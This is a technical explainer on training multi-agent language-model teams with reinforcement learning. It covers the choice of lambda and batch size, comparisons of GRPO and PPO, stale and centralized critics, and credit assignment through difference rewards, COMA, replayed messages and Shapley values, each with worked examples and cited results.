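| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
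| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still leads at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
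| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

GRPO generally caught up later with longer episodes and with lighter bootstrapping. HalfCheetah was also less favourable to GRPO than Pendulum at every matching episode length. HalfCheetah has more inputs and more actions to control, but its physics and rewards also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Removing bootstrapping made little difference in these control tasks. At every batch size, PPO with λ at 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α at 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that much of the critic's benefit at light settings came from serving as a baseline.

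For the language-model tests, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems in one response, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to complete tasks with shell commands over as many as 64 turns. The figures below are average test scores in per cent:

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
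| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal tasks | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal tasks | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal tasks | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The heavily bootstrapped critic is the clearest case of bias that persisted with more samples. In mathematics, it beat GRPO by 2.1 points with four episodes per batch but trailed it by 2 points with 1,024. It was still behind at the largest batch, where lightly bootstrapped PPO matched GRPO.

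The results on terminal tasks are less certain, because each setting had only one training run and the error bars come from testing the same model repeatedly. The critics also had access to information that the policy lacked, such as the tests used to grade the work. In mathematics, removing the equivalent information changed validation accuracy by at most 0.9 points, but Wei and colleagues report no such check for the terminal tasks.

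Counting computing time changes the comparison again. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α at 0.5 and 128 episodes per batch took an estimated 91 GPU-hours to match GRPO with 512 episodes, which took 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. A developer who needs only one run would use about 141, still less than half of GRPO's total. At 2,048 episodes per batch, however, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less computing time. None of these figures includes the processor time for running the sandboxes, which grows roughly with batch size.

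Each run in these comparisons had a fixed number of updates, so the experiments do not show which method would do better with longer training. Wei and colleagues measured alignment and noise only in the control tasks. The formula applies less directly to language-model training, which used an optimizer that rescales the gradient and some data from slightly older policies.

### When several agents learn

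The GAE formula works unchanged with several agents. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train groups of agents to cooperate with teammates that the training algorithm did not control. They proved that the advantage estimates are unbiased whether or not the critic sees those teammates' histories. Including the histories reduces the variance of the estimates if histories that are good for the team in general are also good for the chosen action. In their experiments, critics that saw the histories did at least as well as critics that did not. The proof assumes that the critic itself is unbiased and that the outside teammates never change their policies, and neither assumption is likely to hold when all the agents are learning.

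Value estimates also go out of date as the other agents learn, and *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that bootstrapping from outdated values creates bias that can compound. In Wei and colleagues' terms, this lowers a bootstrapped critic's alignment, so GRPO should catch up at a smaller batch. Noise from the other agents raises the noise scales, which has the opposite effect. In the invented example above, doubling both noise scales moves the crossing from about 4,300 episodes to 8,700, while lowering PPO's alignment from 0.8 to 0.6 moves it to about 700. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether a team needs a larger or smaller batch than a single agent before it can do without a critic.

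Lowering λ also reduces only the noise from later steps. When agents act at the same time, even the one-step error depends on what all of them did, so no choice of λ removes the extra variance that Kuba and colleagues traced to the other agents' choices.

When agents take turns, the weight given to the final result depends on what counts as a step. If training treats each token as a step and the checker writes 2,000 tokens, a fixed λ of 0.95 gives the test result almost no weight in training the proposer. If each turn counts as one step, the result still has a weight of 0.95³, or 0.86, for the first turn of the four-turn episode. A length-adaptive λ based only on the length of the proposer's response would miss the checker's tokens, so H has to include every step between the action and the result.

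Alignment with the true gradient is a less reliable measure of progress when agents have opposing interests. A single agent makes more progress per update by following its true gradient more closely, because nothing else changes. This also holds for a team with one shared payoff when all the agents update at once, provided the updates are small. In a zero-sum game, however, the opponent's update can cancel the gain, and both sides can follow their own gradients accurately without getting any closer to a Nash equilibrium.

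Developers of language-model teams differ on whether to use a critic. Liu and colleagues turned to critics because learning from final payoffs alone needed too many samples, and *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) uses a shared critic for long tasks with sparse rewards. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) instead compares groups of playthroughs, describing a critic as "both difficult and costly" to learn. The reward in that method is itself a learned model, so a critic could also learn that model's early mistakes. The first two choices fit Wei and colleagues' finding that critics help more on longer tasks, but there still seems to be no comparable set of runs that varies batch size and λ with several learning agents.

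### Choosing lambda and batch size

A large batch can make up for noise but not for bias, so it makes little sense to choose λ before the batch size. The procedure below draws on the single-agent results, so its starting values are guesses when training several agents.

1. Work out the largest batch the budget allows, including the cost of sandboxes, tools and critic pretraining. If episodes are short and cheap, try GRPO first.

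2. If a critic looks worthwhile, set its own λ to 1 and compare its predictions with real final payoffs. Do this separately for each agent and for early and late steps, because an average can hide a critic that is wrong mainly about positions the checker creates.

3. For the policy, start with light bootstrapping. An α between 0.5 and 1.5 gives the real result a weight of roughly 0.14 to 0.51 at the first step of a long episode. With only a few steps, start with λ at 1, since there is less noise to remove.

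4. Run a small grid with two or three batch sizes, each four times the last. At each size, compare the chosen λ with λ = 1 and with GRPO. Use several random seeds, and judge the runs by final payoffs on tasks kept out of training. In competitive games, also test against opponents that did not take part in training.

5. Look at how the gaps change as the batch grows. If the lower λ leads at small batches and draws level at large ones, it was mainly saving samples. If it falls behind λ = 1 as the batch grows, suspect bias, and raise λ or improve the critic before paying for more episodes. If every method is still improving at the largest batch, noise is probably still the main limit.

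6. Choose the cheapest combination that reaches the required score, and repeat a small part of the comparison later in training. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that lower lambdas gave faster early progress and higher ones better final results. With several agents there is a further reason to repeat it, because a λ that suited the critic early on may be too low after the other agents have changed.

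Every run should calculate the advantages before updating the critic on the same episodes. Schulman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the critic fits the new batch so closely that every one-step error becomes zero and the policy has nothing to learn from.

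## Training a value estimator while the other agents keep changing

A critic learns from episodes the agents have already played, so every update to any agent's policy makes the critic's estimates a little more out of date.

### How a critic falls behind

A typical training cycle has four steps:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies.
2. The critic scores every turn in the batch.
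3. Each agent's policy changes in the direction that the scores favour.
4. The critic learns from the same batch.

The critic that scores the turns in step 2 was last trained on the previous batch, so it is one policy update behind. Step 4 trains it on the new batch, but by then step 3 has replaced the policies that played that batch.

How much the other agents' changes harm training depends on what the critic learns from. Suppose the proposer can start with a quick plan or a careful one. The quick plan always leads to a draft with one flaw at turn 4, and the checker repairs 80% of such flaws, so every position after the quick plan is worth 0.8. The careful plan leads to a pass 60% of the time. Then, as in the earlier example, the checker's repair rate falls to 30%. The careful plan is now better, but the critic still values every position after the quick plan at 0.8.

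If the critic bootstraps from one turn to the next, it uses the test results to update only its value for the position before turn 4. It updates its value for the position before turn 3 toward its old value for the position before turn 4, and its value for the position before turn 2 toward its old value for the position before turn 3. In the table below, each update moves a value halfway to its target, and the batches are large enough that the average payoff on the quick route is 0.3.

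| Critic updates since the checker changed | Before turn 4 | Before turn 3 | Before turn 2 | Before turn 2, if trained on real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The proposer picks its plan at turn 1, so its one-step error depends on the estimated value before turn 2. Training favours the quick plan, which is the wrong one, for the five policy updates during which that estimate stays above 0.6. If the critic had learned from real results, training would favour the quick plan for only one update.

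In practice the checker keeps changing. Because of those five updates, it also receives more flawed drafts, which changes what it learns next. If the true value keeps falling by 2 percentage points per update, the bootstrapped critic's error settles at 2 points before turn 4, 6 before turn 3 and 10 before turn 2, whereas a critic trained on real results is off by 2 points before every turn. A higher λ in the critic's target gives errors between these two cases. A neural network shares its parameters among positions, so its errors will be less regular than these.

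According to *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, whether such errors destabilize training depends on the learning rate and how drastically the policies change. One precaution is to let the critic learn faster than the agents. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, which trained single agents, the critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's.

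### One critic for the team or one for each agent

A decentralized critic estimates the return from one agent's history, which is everything that agent has observed and done. A centralized critic receives the histories of all the agents. Developers discard the critic after training, so in either case each agent can act on its own information alone. The one-step error formula is the same, except that agent i's history (hᵢ) or all the histories together (h) replace the position.

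It seems natural that a critic with more information would train better agents. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2023), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if both kinds of critic are exact, they give the same policy gradient on average. An exact decentralized action value is the average of the centralized one over everything the other agents might have seen and done:

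Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The score term ∇ log π(aᵢ|hᵢ) depends only on agent i's own history and action, so it stays fixed while the other agents' histories and actions vary. Multiplying it by Q and then averaging over them therefore gives the same result as multiplying it by Qᵢ.

As in Kuba and colleagues' comparison, however, the centralized critic's updates are noisier. Leaving aside a constant that comes from discounting, they have extra variance of

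E[ Var( Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ) · ‖∇ log π(aᵢ|hᵢ)‖² ]

which can't be negative. A two-agent breakfast game from Lyu and colleagues shows where the variance comes from. One agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk pays 3, pickles with vodka pays 1, and the other combinations pay nothing. If the second agent picks at random, a centralized critic scores cereal as 3 half the time and 0 the other half. A decentralized critic always scores it as 1.5. The average is the same, but the centralized score has a variance of 2.25 and the decentralized score has none.

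The centralized critic's values are easier to learn. Cereal with milk always gives a reward of 3, so the critic can learn that value from a single try. The decentralized critic has to average a mixture of 3s and 0s, and its estimate of 1.5 is correct only while the other agent picks milk half the time. If that share rises to 90%, the correct value becomes 2.7 and the decentralized critic has to learn it again, while the centralized critic's values stay the same. In tasks longer than this one-step game, a centralized critic's values also become outdated, because they depend on what all the agents will do later.

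Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off, in which centralized critics tend to have less bias and decentralized ones give less noisy policy updates. The theorem assumes that each critic is exact for the agents' current policies, which would be roughly true if the policies changed infinitely slowly. Lyu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and a critic that lags behind the current policies violates it.

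The result about noise also applies only to updates that multiply the score term by the critic's action value. Many methods instead use the one-step error, whose reward and next position already depend on what the other agents did. A centralized critic can then remove some of the noise. Suppose the chance of passing is either 0.9 or 0.1, equally often, depending on a teammate's history, and agent i cannot tell which. At the last turn, subtracting a decentralized value of 0.5 from the payoff leaves a variance of 0.25, while subtracting the centralized value of 0.9 or 0.1 leaves 0.09. This is consistent with McAlinden and colleagues' finding that a critic with access to teammates' histories can have lower variance.

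Even a centralized critic with correct value estimates may not help the agents coordinate. In the Climb Game, two agents each pick one of three actions. They get 11 if both pick the first, but −30 if one picks the first and the other the second. Against a partner who picks at random, the first agent's three actions are worth an average of about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so training pushes it towards the third. The centralized critic's estimate of 11 for the best pair is correct, but the agents rarely play that pair, and the −30 outcomes outweigh it. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the agents settled on the third action, which gave them 5. A single controller that chose both actions found the pair worth 11.

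Centralized and decentralized critics performed about equally well in most of the benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues tried. Decentralized critics did better in a few, including a game of catching a moving target, where their lead grew as the grid expanded from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12. A larger grid leaves each agent less certain about what its partner has observed, which adds noise to updates made with a centralized critic.

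### Critics that receive only the hidden state

In a simulator, a critic can also receive the true state of the environment, which the agents cannot observe directly. Many methods give the critic this state but not the agents' histories. Lyu and colleagues proved that this can bias the policy gradient even if the critic has learned its values perfectly, because the agents' next actions depend on their histories, which the state does not contain.

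Suppose a draft contains a flaw that the checker repairs 90% of the time if it has run a diagnostic and 30% of the time otherwise. If the two situations are equally common, a critic that receives only the draft assigns both a value of 0.6. Running the diagnostic raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9, but the draft is unchanged, so the one-step error is zero and the checker gets no credit for finding out what was wrong.

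Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, has the same structure. Two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can listen for clues, which are right 85% of the time, or open a door. Lyu and colleagues calculated the values for agents that listen twice and then open the more promising door. When both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they open the right-hand door next, which yields an average of 19.93. An exact state-only critic assigns listening again a value of −18.175, whatever the agents have heard and wherever the tiger is.

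Giving the critic both the state and the histories removes this bias. In theory, this critic produces the noisiest action-value updates of those Lyu and colleagues compared, but it often did best in their experiments, apparently because its values were easier to learn. State-only critics did best in most of the StarCraft combat scenarios, where an agent's latest observation contains nearly everything it needs. They are riskier when agents have to gather information, as language-model agents do when they read files or run tests.

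### Shared and separate critics for language models

Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training pairs of small language models. CoLLM-CC uses one centralized critic, CoLLM-DC gives each agent its own critic, and MAGRPO has no critic. The agents respond at the same time and share one reward.

For the writing tasks, two 1.7-billion-parameter models summarized Reddit posts or expanded scientific abstracts into introductions. For coding, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function while a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the main program, and they could revise once after feedback. For building, a 3-billion- and a 4-billion-parameter model placed blocks in Minecraft over four turns, either to spell a string of letters or to build a house while fighting off spiders. The building score is the space covered by both the finished structure and the target, divided by the space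 covered by at least one of them. All the scores below are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Task | Turns | MAGRPO | Separate critics | Centralized critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions | 1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Coding, tests passed | 2 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Building letters | 4 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Building a house | 4 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

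The three methods score within two points of each other on the writing tasks. These tasks last one turn, so there is no later position to bootstrap from, and both kinds of critic act only as baselines. Even so, the separate critics are slow to converge when the task is writing introductions.

In coding, MAGRPO finished almost level with the centralized critic but took about 5,000 timesteps to stabilize, while the centralized critic took about 2,000. The separate critics began to oscillate late in training, at around 4,500 timesteps. Their final pass rate was 59.1%, below the 62.5% that the same two models achieved without training when they worked one after the other.

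The largest gap is in building letters, where the centralized critic beat MAGRPO by about 18 points and the separate critics by about 24. MAGRPO may have trailed partly because branching limited it to two samples per turn. The centralized critic's lead was much smaller in the house task, although its players also ended with more health (86.4%, versus 80.2% for MAGRPO and 43.8% for separate critics).

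Liu and colleagues attribute the separate critics' failure in the building tasks to non-stationarity that accumulates over four turns. This fits the worked example above, in which errors grew with each bootstrapped turn. But the separate critics also had less information about the other agent, which would have hurt them even if that agent had never changed. Training one agent while keeping the other fixed would help separate the two explanations. All the critics learned from one-step bootstrapped targets, so the experiment also doesn't show whether separate critics would have done better learning from real results.

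These results look less favourable to decentralized critics than Lyu and colleagues' benchmarks. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues used one-step errors, which remove much of a decentralized critic's theoretical advantage of lower noise. Another is that a critic trained for a few thousand timesteps with a changing partner is probably far from exact. Every test used two models of at most 4 billion parameters and lasted at most four turns, so it is hard to say how large the gaps would be with larger models and dozens of turns.

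*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (October 2026), by some of the same researchers, extends the centralized critic. A small recurrent network keeps a running summary of the information each agent has about the task and its partner. The network learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's actions. After each episode, a labelling program uses the full record to provide the correct answers for every turn, so the network gets feedback even when the reward comes only at the end. The critic takes the agents' summaries as input instead of their full histories.

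The table gives success rates, or answer-matching scores for the two search tasks, in per cent:

| Task | Earlier centralized critic | Partner prediction only | Task prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Cross-lingual search | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Multi-source search | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
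| Phone tools | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| File system | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Predicting the partner's actions could help with staleness, because the network can detect a change in the partner's behavior without waiting for the payoff to change. The results are only indirect evidence of this. Both the agents and the critic received the summaries, so some of the improvement may come from better-informed agents. The critic still learned from one-step bootstrapped targets. All six tasks had two agents, and the bridge task had only nine scenarios, split six and three.

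### Where the critic's training labels come from

Training the critic on observed results instead of bootstrapped targets keeps its old errors out of its training labels, but the results are noisy. Averaging over older episodes reduces the noise but makes the labels stale again, because those episodes reflect how the other agents used to behave.

For example, suppose 25 episodes in each batch pass through a position worth about 0.3, and its value changes by 2 percentage points with every policy update. The average result from the latest batch has a standard error of about 9 points. Averaging the last four batches cuts the standard error to about 4.6 points, but the estimate then lags the current value by 3 points. With 16 batches, the standard error falls to 2.3 points and the lag grows to 15. A moderate amount of old data is best here, and the right amount shrinks as the agents change faster.

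Search can provide more results for the same position. *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a scorer for teams of language models. At each turn, a tree search samples several possible messages from the agent whose turn it is and plays them through to a final answer, which counts as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The label for a message is the average result of all the playthroughs that included it, so no person has to label individual steps.

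The scorer does not learn to predict these averages directly. Training takes pairs of messages that follow the same position and raises the score of the one with the better average, using the loss

−log [ exp V(s⁺) / (exp V(s⁺) + exp V(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the position after the better message and s⁻ the position after the worse one.

Yazdani and colleagues then used the scorer to guide a search by teams of 1.5-billion-parameter agents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH), a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and a logic test (LogiQA). The outcome scorer was trained on the same playthroughs but scored only finished answers.

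| Guide for the search | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own probabilities | 62.5 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 36.5 |
| Outcome scorer, 1.5 billion parameters | 66.8 | 45.3 | 66.2 | 40.2 |
| MASPRM, 1.5 billion | 69.8 | 47.3 | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| Outcome scorer, 7 billion | 68.4 | 46.2 | 67.1 | 41.4 |
| MASPRM, 7 billion | 82.9 | 51.8 | 75.2 | 45.5 |

Scoring intermediate messages helped most when the search had to decide which of them to pursue. When the task was only to choose among five finished answers, the smaller MASPRM matched the outcome scorer or trailed it by up to 1.2 points. A 7-billion-parameter scorer that read the team's full transcript beat one limited to the acting agent's view by 2.2 to 5.5 points.

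The agents in these experiments did not learn, so the experiments did not test whether MASPRM can keep up with changing policies. Yazdani and colleagues did test a MASPRM scorer trained on one family of models with agents from another, and it improved the search by 8.7 to 13.0 points over using the agents' own probabilities. This suggests that rankings of messages can remain reasonably reliable when the agents change, though the new agents had not trained against the scorer either.

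Using such a scorer as a critic would require some changes. Its loss compares only messages that follow the same position, so adding 5 to all their scores would leave the loss unchanged. A one-step error compares a position with the one before it, which requires scores on a common scale. The labels also reflect play with a search that favours promising messages, so they are probably too high for agents that play without one. Finally, new labels would require new searches as the agents learned, which would bring back the computation needed for branching.

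### Testing the critic against real results

The formula for explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's accuracy, is

EV = 1 − Var(target − prediction) / Var(target)

A value of 1 means the predictions match the target exactly, apart from any constant difference. But *Best Practice Critic Optimization* showed that a critic can score close to 1 against a bootstrapped target while training remains unstable.

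A stale critic can have the same problem. Suppose it values one kind of draft at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and the two are equally common. The checker has since changed, and the true chances of passing are now 0.2 and 0.8. If the critic gives the next position the same value as the current one, its explained variance against a one-step target is 1. Against the actual passes and fails it is −1.08, which is worse than predicting the same number every time. Even a perfect critic would score only 0.36 against those outcomes, because the rest of their variance is chance.

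For this reason, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* measures explained variance against the observed final reward. The episodes should be new to the critic, since it may have memorized the results of old ones. When several agents are learning, it also helps to calculate explained variance separately for each agent and turn, because the worked example suggests that errors are largest early in the episode.

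Explained variance can still fail to reveal that a critic's predictions are all off by the same amount. Suppose two kinds of draft, again equally common, used to pass 90% and 50% of the time, and a less careful checker has reduced these rates to 50% and 10%. A critic that still predicts 0.9 and 0.5 has an explained variance of 0.19 against real results, the same as a critic that predicts the correct 0.5 and 0.1. Comparing the average prediction with the average payoff reveals the 40-point error.

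A good critic can have a low explained variance. In the earlier example where a teammate's history made the chance of passing 0.9 or 0.1, an exact centralized critic has an explained variance of 0.64 and an exact decentralized one has 0, although by the theorem both can give the same average gradient. The measure is therefore better for following one critic over time than for choosing between the two kinds. A higher explained variance also does not guarantee better agents. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, giving the critic the grading rubric for open-ended questions raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

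To measure staleness, a developer can save a copy of the critic and test it on new episodes after every few policy updates. If the copy's error grows quickly, the agents are changing fast enough to make its value estimates unreliable, and the developer can update the critic more often, slow the agents' learning, or rely less on bootstrapping.

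## Dividing the credit for a step among several agents

Even an accurate critic shows only that a step improved the team's position, not which agent improved it. Suppose the proposer and the checker now act at the same time. The proposer can repair a bug or wait, and the checker can rewrite a settings file or wait. The repair raises the chance of passing by 0.5, while the rewrite is a mistake that lowers it by 0.2.

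| Value after the step | Checker waits | Checker rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer waits | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Proposer repairs | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both agents usually wait, so the position starts with a value of about 0.3. In one episode, the proposer repairs and the checker rewrites. The value rises to 0.6, and a shared score gives both agents +0.3. Training on that episode makes the checker more likely to rewrite, although the team would have done better without the rewrite.

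Over many episodes, waiting still earns a higher shared score on average, because the rewrite scores 0.2 less whatever the proposer does. But the proposer's choices add noise. If it repairs the bug half the time, its choice moves the checker's score by 0.5, more than twice the 0.2 difference that the checker has to detect. This is the extra variance that Kuba and colleagues traced to the other agents' choices. To remove it, a designer has to work out what would have happened if one agent had acted differently and the others had acted the same.

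### Difference rewards

A difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had if one agent had taken a default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it as

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

where a is what all the agents did, a₋ᵢ is what everyone except agent i did, and cᵢ is agent i's default action. If the default is to wait and the values above serve as results, the proposer gets 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 and the checker gets 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The second term does not depend on agent i's action, so within one step, anything that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's result by the same amount.

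Finding the second term normally requires a sensible default and a simulator, with a separate run for each agent. Standing still may be a natural default for a robot, but it is less clear what a checker's default message should be.

Over several steps, difference rewards can also reward an agent for repairing damage it caused. Suppose the only payoff comes from the final tests, and the checker breaks the program early on and repairs it at the last turn. The checker gets no penalty for the damage, because the immediate reward at that step is 0 whether or not it breaks the program. It then gets a difference reward of almost 1 for the repair, because the program would have failed the tests if the checker had waited at the last turn. Comparing the results of whole continuations, instead of immediate rewards, would penalize the checker for the damage.

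### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, needs neither a simulator nor a default action. It uses a centralized critic to compare an agent's action with the agent's own average behaviour:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ|hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

The sum runs over every action a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If the checker rewrites half the time, this baseline is 0.7 when the proposer has repaired the bug and 0.2 when the proposer has waited. In both cases rewriting gets −0.1 and waiting gets +0.1, so the proposer's choice no longer affects the checker's scores.

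This baseline adds no bias, even if it is inaccurate. The only actions it depends on are the other agents', so it is constant once those are fixed, and the earlier proof still applies. The proof does require the agents to choose independently, given their histories.

The bias comes from the first term, Q(s, a), which the same critic has to estimate. Suppose the critic values the combination of repair and rewrite at 0.9 instead of 0.6. With the bug repaired, the baseline becomes 0.85, rewriting gets +0.05 and waiting gets −0.05, so training favours rewriting, the worse choice. Using the real payoff as the first term would remove the bias. The average scores would then be −0.25 for rewriting and −0.05 for waiting, which differ by the correct 0.2 even though the baseline is wrong. However, the score would again include luck from the rest of the episode.

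Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum if the critic has a special form, learns from full returns and adapts faster than the policies. Their experiments used an ordinary neural network with λ at 0.8, so the proof does not cover them. The agents were units in StarCraft battles and received rewards for damage at every step. A useful comparison is with a version that kept the centralized action values but subtracted an ordinary state value:

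| Battle | Ordinary baseline, win rate | COMA, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 39% | 47% |

The averages come from 35 training runs per method. The gain is clearest in the battle with five wraiths. In the other three battles, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and gives one value for each action of the agent in question. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000. For a language model, however, an action is a whole message, and no critic can give a value for every possible message.

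### Replaying alternative messages

Designers can instead sample a few alternative messages and play each one through to the end. C3, a method from *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes another message from the same policy, and lets the rest of the team continue. An alternative's credit is its average payoff minus the average payoff of the other alternatives.

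This estimate is unbiased if the record of the run contains everything that affects what happens next. But Zhang proves that when the text log omits a hidden variable, even the sign of an action's credit may be impossible to determine. A database that an earlier tool call changed would also have to be restored to its old state.

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic on a two-agent mathematics team, in which one agent plans and the other solves. With four continuations per message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same playthroughs reached 0.29, and it still scored lower than C3 when trained on two to four times as much data.

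Models trained with C3 scored 82.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for a centralized critic. These scores are averages over five runs per method, with answers limited to 512 tokens. The advantage was much smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens and one model per method. In that comparison, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points across four tests, compared with 1.2 points for the centralized critic.

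For m alternatives that share B continuations, the noise in one credit estimate has a variance of

σ²m² / (B(m − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the payoff after a given message. The number of agents does not appear, but longer teams can still make credit harder to measure. When Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves, the rankings of the first agent's messages agreed at 0.64 in the two-agent team, 0.15 in a five-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The first message in the long chain made so little difference to the result that there was almost nothing to rank.

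*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a difference reward using a comparison that takes less computation: it removes the agent. In a language-model team, later agents then see a blank where the removed agent's message would normally be. Chen and colleagues show that this shifts the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount. The ranking of the alternatives stays the same, but comparisons between agents become unreliable, and more playthroughs do not reduce the error.

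### Shapley values

Difference rewards don't always add up to the team's gain. If the proposer and the checker each fix the same bug, removing either one doesn't change the result, so both get zero credit. If the work passes only when both do their part, each gets credit for the whole improvement.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by imagining that the agents join the team one at a time. An agent's share is the amount it adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders:

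φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the result with only the agents in S taking part, and the sum runs over every group S that excludes agent i. With two agents there are two orders, so the proposer's share is

φ_P = ½[v(P) − v(nobody)] + ½[v(both) − v(C)]

In the opening example, this is ½(0.8 − 0.3) + ½(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.5. The checker's share is ½(0.1 − 0.3) + ½(0.6 − 0.8) = −0.2. Together they make up the rise of 0.3. The shares match the difference rewards because neither agent's effect depends on the other. In the next table it does:

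| Case | Nobody | Proposer only | Checker only | Both | Difference reward, each | Shapley share, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fix the same bug | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Each makes half of a fix | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The shares now add up to the gain of 0.5, but they are the same in both cases, even though one agent is unnecessary in the first. Shapley division therefore does little to discourage duplicated work in a small team.

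The main drawback is the amount of computation. An exact division needs the value of every possible group of agents, which means 4 groups for two agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If each value takes 100 playthroughs, ten agents need about 100,000 for a single position. Sampling random orders of arrival takes less computation but adds noise. A critic can also learn the group values, though *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes unstable training in earlier methods to the need to learn so many of them.

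### Shapley credit in teams of language models

Dividing the credit takes almost no extra computation when a group's result can be calculated from work the agents have already done. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a task of this kind. Four or eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model search documents for contradictory statements, and the team submits every pair that any agent reports. The value of a smaller group is the score of its members' combined reports, so no further playthroughs are necessary. Every agent that reports a correct pair gets credit for it, and a wrong pair reduces only the credit of the agent that reported it.

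The score is F1, which is 2h/(r + t) for a team that reports r pairs, h of them correct, when there are t to find. Precision is the share of reported pairs that are correct. The results below, in per cent, follow 40 training steps:

| Training reward | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3 | 10.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Each agent's own success | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
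| Shared team score | 15.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 15.9 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

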